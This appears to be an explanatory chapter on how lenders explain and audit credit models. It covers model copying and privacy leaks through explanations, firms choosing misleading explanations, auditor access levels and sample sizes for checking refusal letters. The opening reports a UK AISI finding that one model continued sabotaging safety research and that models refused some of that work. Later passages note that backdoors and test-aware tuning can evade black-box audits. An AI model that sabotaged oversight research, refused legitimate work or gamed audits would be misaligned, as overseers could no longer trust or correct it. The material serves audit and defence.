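The entry names the version because a result for one version may not hold for the next. In one study of Anthropic's models, UK AISI found that Mythos Preview continued sabotage at roughly twice the rate of Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 did not appear to behave this way. A lender that rents a language model should therefore check that any audit the supplier cites covers the version the lender uses.

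The lender should also report the limits of such an audit, as well as its main finding. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models sabotaged safety research and reported "no confirmed instances", which is a narrower claim than saying that the models don't do it. Two of the models frequently refused to do some of the work, so the researchers had less behaviour to judge.

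A probe's flag, a feature's label or a sentence of decoded text should go into the file as a lead, with the method and layer it came from. It becomes a finding when someone changes the input or the model and the behaviour changes as expected from the lead. If the decoded text for a refused application mentions the applicant's nationality, the lender can change the nationality and repeat the 20-run test it used for the freelance translator.

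## Deciding who may see how much of the model

In its entry on hidden faults, the invented lender admits that nobody tried combinations of three or more fields. A supervisor needs to know this, but a fraudster who read it would know to start with those combinations. Much of what a lender produces to explain its model carries the same risk. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, list the usual reasons for keeping a model secret: competitors could copy it, people could game it, and it might leak information about the people whose records were used to train it.

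Gaming means changing a feature without changing what the feature is supposed to measure. In the four-factor example, the lender told the applicant that it would have approved her if she had owed $3,000 instead of $8,500. She could pay off $5,500, which would make her a safer borrower. She could also pay down the card with $5,500 borrowed from her brother until the card company reported the lower balance, and look safer while owing as much as before. If enough applicants did this, utilisation would predict default less well.

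Keeping a credit model secret does little to stop applicants from gaming it, because an American adverse action notice must name credit utilisation if it was a principal reason for the decision. It helps more to choose features that are hard to fake, such as the average balance over a year instead of the latest balance.

### What explanations give away

Anyone who can send a model enough cases and see its answers can train a copy, and explanations reduce the number of cases needed. Milli and colleagues studied explanations that list how steeply the score rises with each feature. In a linear model those slopes are the model's weights, so a single explanation reveals all of them. Copying the simplest image classifier in the experiments took one explained answer, compared with 784 plain ones. For a somewhat larger network that reads handwritten digits, the copy reached 95% accuracy after 10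 explained answers, compared with 1,000 plain ones. For the two largest networks, explanations reduced the number of answers needed about tenfold. Smoothing the explanations, a common way to make them easier to read, made practically no difference.

A refusal letter contains no slopes, and a ranked list of reasons without numbers is of little help to someone trying to copy the model. Counterfactuals reveal more, because each one marks a point close to the line between refusal and approval. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. In one attack, on census data, the copy agreed with the original in about 93% of cases after 1,000 queries. Later attacks recovered some decision trees exactly.

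If a model adds up ten straight-line effects, someone could work out its whole boundary from ten exact counterfactuals given to sufficiently different applicants, so a lender should round them. For example, "$3,000 or less" is still true if the real limit is $3,042. Letters to real applicants are a small risk, since few competitors would submit hundreds of loan applications, but an online eligibility checker that returns a counterfactual to any visitor is much riskier.

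Explanations can also expose people in the training data. In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's record was used in training. If a lender trained a model only on customers in debt-repayment plans, for instance, learning that someone's record was used would reveal that they were in such a plan. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested an attacker who held a set of records, half of them from the training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Slope-based explanations helped the attacker on shopping records with 600 features and hospital stays with 6,170. On two tables with far fewer features, covering diabetic patients and census respondents, the attacker did no better than guessing.

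Memorisation probably explains much of the difference. The shopping model was right on 100% of its training cases and 75% of new ones, while the census model was right on 85% of both. A lender that already compares a model's accuracy on training cases and new ones therefore also learns something about this risk.

Methods that explain a decision by showing the training records that influenced it most are far more dangerous. Shokri and colleagues found that showing the top five exposed about a quarter of the training records on average, and 63% of the diabetic patients' records. Children under ten made up 0.2% of the patients, and the method exposed all of them. Not every minority was more exposed than average, and Black people in the census data were less so. A lender should therefore not explain a refusal by showing the applicant other borrowers' files.

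The evidence on credit data is mixed. Oksuz and colleagues cite a study that used the distance between a person's record and its counterfactual to guess whether the person was in the training data. On home-equity credit records, the attack correctly flagged 5.13% of the people in the training data while wrongly flagging 1% of those outside it. In several tests on other datasets, it performed close to random guessing.

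An explanation can reveal the data of the person it describes. In the invented scorecard, anyone with the table can infer from a contribution of 0.8 for utilisation that the applicant uses more than 80% of her limit. Researchers have reconstructed people's inputs from Shapley values on commercial services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. This can work even if the person's record was never in the training data. The contributions in a lender's decision log therefore need the same protection as bank statements.

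### How far defences work

Oksuz and colleagues found no defence that covers every kind of leak. Differential privacy, the strongest protection for training records, adds calibrated noise during training so that no single record can change the model much.

| Defence | What it protects | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy in training | People in the training data | The applicant's own data, and the model itself |
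| Noise in the explanations | Depends on the attack; often training data | Slopes or contributions that the attacker works out from the model's answers |
| Limits on queries | The model, against many queries from one account | Attacks that need few queries or use many accounts |
| Access controls and deletion dates | Stored explanations | Explanations that the recipient passes on |

*DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging results for altering the explanations. Adding noise, capping extreme values and hiding some of the contributions cut membership leakage by 46.5% to 95%, and the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. But all the tests used images. Oksuz and colleagues review another experiment, in which distorting the explanations reduced a copied model's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

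Counterfactual explanations are hard to protect without making them worse. In *Explanations Leak*, Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues (2026) found that counterfactuals strengthened membership inference attacks, raising their accuracy from 58% to 77% in one test on brain recordings. They also found that defences had to trade privacy against the model's accuracy and the quality of the explanation.

Adding noise to the explanation in a refusal notice is a poor choice, because it could push a principal reason off the list. A lender can instead leave out how much each factor contributed. The applicant needs the name of each factor and her own value for it, but she can spot an error without knowing that a factor added 0.9 to her log-odds.

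### When the firm has a reason to mislead

The firm controls both the model and the explanation, and may prefer that nobody learns how it decides. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that decided purely on race or gender, yet LIME and SHAP gave innocuous-looking explanations for them. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites later proofs that a firm can hide such discrimination even if everyone can see the model's predictions, as long as the auditor relies on explanations and does not inspect the model.

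Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that a firm can mislead without cheating. An engineer looking for a bug wants the most informative explanation, but a bank writing to a rejected applicant who might sue wants one she cannot contest. A complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so the bank can choose among many defensible ones because it controls the explanation method and its settings, the reference data, and the model itself.

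On a German credit dataset with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. Fewer than half of those that worked for a boosted-tree model also worked for a logistic regression. On medical data, two models that agreed on 94% of their predictions could give different explanations for the same case. A bank with 100 true explanations to choose from could tell an applicant about her savings and omit a personal characteristic that, if different, would also have changed the result.

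American lenders have less freedom than this, because the reasons they give must be the principal factors they actually scored. But they still choose the reference profile, and that choice can change the leading reason. Even a lender that fixes its method in advance could pick one that gives convenient reasons overall.

Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who wants to catch misleading explanations must be able to send cases to the model, even just to check that an explanation has anything to do with it. Once she can do that, they say, she should ignore the firm's explanations and test the decisions directly, for example by comparing refusal rates between groups on data she chose. They conclude that lawmakers who don't want to give firms this discretion have to require readable models, although they knew of no research on whether readable models resist manipulation better.

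The argument is convincing for discrimination, where a firm has a strong incentive to choose a flattering explanation, but it goes too far in treating explanations as redundant. The applicant cannot query the model, and the lender's letter may be her only chance to notice that somebody else's late payment was counted against her. The lender also has a legal duty to make the letter accurate, so somebody must compare the letters with the model.

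### What an auditor needs to see

An auditor who receives only explanations has to trust the party she is auditing. She needs the model and the decision log. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several levels of access:

- Black-box access lets the auditor send in cases and see the outputs.
- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as probabilities or some of a network's activations.
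- White-box access opens everything inside the model, including its parameters, and lets the auditor retrain it.
- Outside-the-box access covers the surrounding material: training data, code, documents and the firm's own test results.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum, because it yields evidence about the system itself, not just the firm's description of it. Such access is enough to test how the model responds to altered records or to compare its results across groups. Casper and colleagues argue that it is unreliable for finding rare failures such as backdoors, and that a firm that knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to suit them.

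How much access an audit needs depends partly on how far the auditor trusts the firm. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) found that auditors can partly make up for limited access with more data or computing power, and that deeper access often improved results only slightly. Access mattered much more for detecting manipulation, since faking many layers of internal activity is harder than changing one output.

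Auditors also need the system to stay the same while they work. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) describes a 2020 study of political polarisation on Facebook during which the algorithm changed without notice. In other cases, companies delayed or withheld data, or shared data that contained errors. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), an outside audit of the social network, had access to only part of the code and lists the questions that could not be settled without asking the engineers or seeing undisclosed settings. A lender's cutoff is such a setting, and an applicant's score cannot explain a refusal without it.

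An audit contract should therefore cover the exact model version, the cutoffs and other settings, the complete log, and interviews with the staff who run the system. The lender can also give the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of each version on the day it goes into use. This short code changes if anyone alters the file, so the auditor can later confirm that she has the model that made the decisions.

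None of this requires the lender to hand over a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues describe letting auditors run any analysis they like on a model without being able to copy its parameters. They also suggest secure rooms and legal duties of confidentiality, which have precedents in other industries' audits.

### Who gets what

| Recipient | Receives | Does not receive |
|---|---|---|
| The person affected | The decision, the principal reasons with her own values, one or two changes that would have altered the result, and how to correct data or ask for a review | Weights, numerical contributions, other people's data |
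| The auditor | Supervised use of the model, the settings, the decision log, the letters and the test reports | Copies to take away |
| The supervisor | The full technical file, including known faults and searches that failed, and the log on request | Nothing relevant, though the lender should mark trade secrets |

The first row is a starting point, and Colorado's adopted rules may require more. In the EU, a lender may also have to disclose more, because if it wants to withhold part of an explanation as a trade secret, it must let the authority or a court decide whether it can.

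Within the lender, access to the list of unfixed faults needs the tightest control. Staff who write refusal letters don't need to see the list, and the lender should record who opens it.

### Recomputing a sample of notices

With this access, an auditor can check whether the letters match the model. She draws refusals at random from the log, recomputes the reasons for each with the model version and reference profile in use at the time, and compares them with those in the letter.

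Suppose that 5% of all the letters are wrong. The chance that one randomly chosen letter matches is 0.95, and the chance that 59 all match is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. So if she checks 59 and finds no mismatch, she can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. The 95% describes the method: if 5% or more of the letters were wrong, a clean sample would turn up less than one time in 20. For any error rate p, the number of letters she needs is

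n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

rounded up. For 5% this gives 58.4, so 59, and for 1% it gives 298.1, so 299. The total number of refusals hardly matters if it is large. An error rate just under 5% still means almost 500 wrong letters in 10,000, so a large lender should pay for the 299.

If one of the 59 letters doesn't match, the true error rate could be nearly 8%. To allow for one mismatch, an auditor has to decide beforehand to check 93 letters for the 5% limit, or 473 for the 1% limit. She can't start with 59 and add more only if she finds a mismatch.

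A random sample can easily miss errors concentrated in a small group. If every letter to one broker's applicants is wrong, and those applicants make up 2% of refusals, a sample of 59 has a 30% chance of including none of them. The auditor should draw a separate sample of 59 from each group she is worried about.

The sample also depends on the log being complete. To check that, she can compare the number of applications received with the number of approvals, refusals and withdrawals, and ask some applicants for the letters they got. She also needs a separate sample of approvals, because the model may have a backdoor.

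Even a perfect match shows only that the lender followed its own procedure. If a late payment on the applicant's record belongs to someone else, the recomputed reasons will include it too, so the auditor has to trace some values back to the credit report and the application form. If the lender chose a reference profile that keeps an awkward factor off the list, all 59 letters will still match. She should repeat the calculation with her own reference profile and run a faithfulness test that the lender's method does not pass automatically.

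A biased model can produce accurate letters, so matching all 299 letters also doesn't show whether the model discriminates. To check for discrimination, the auditor has to compare refusal rates, and later default rates, between groups across the whole log.
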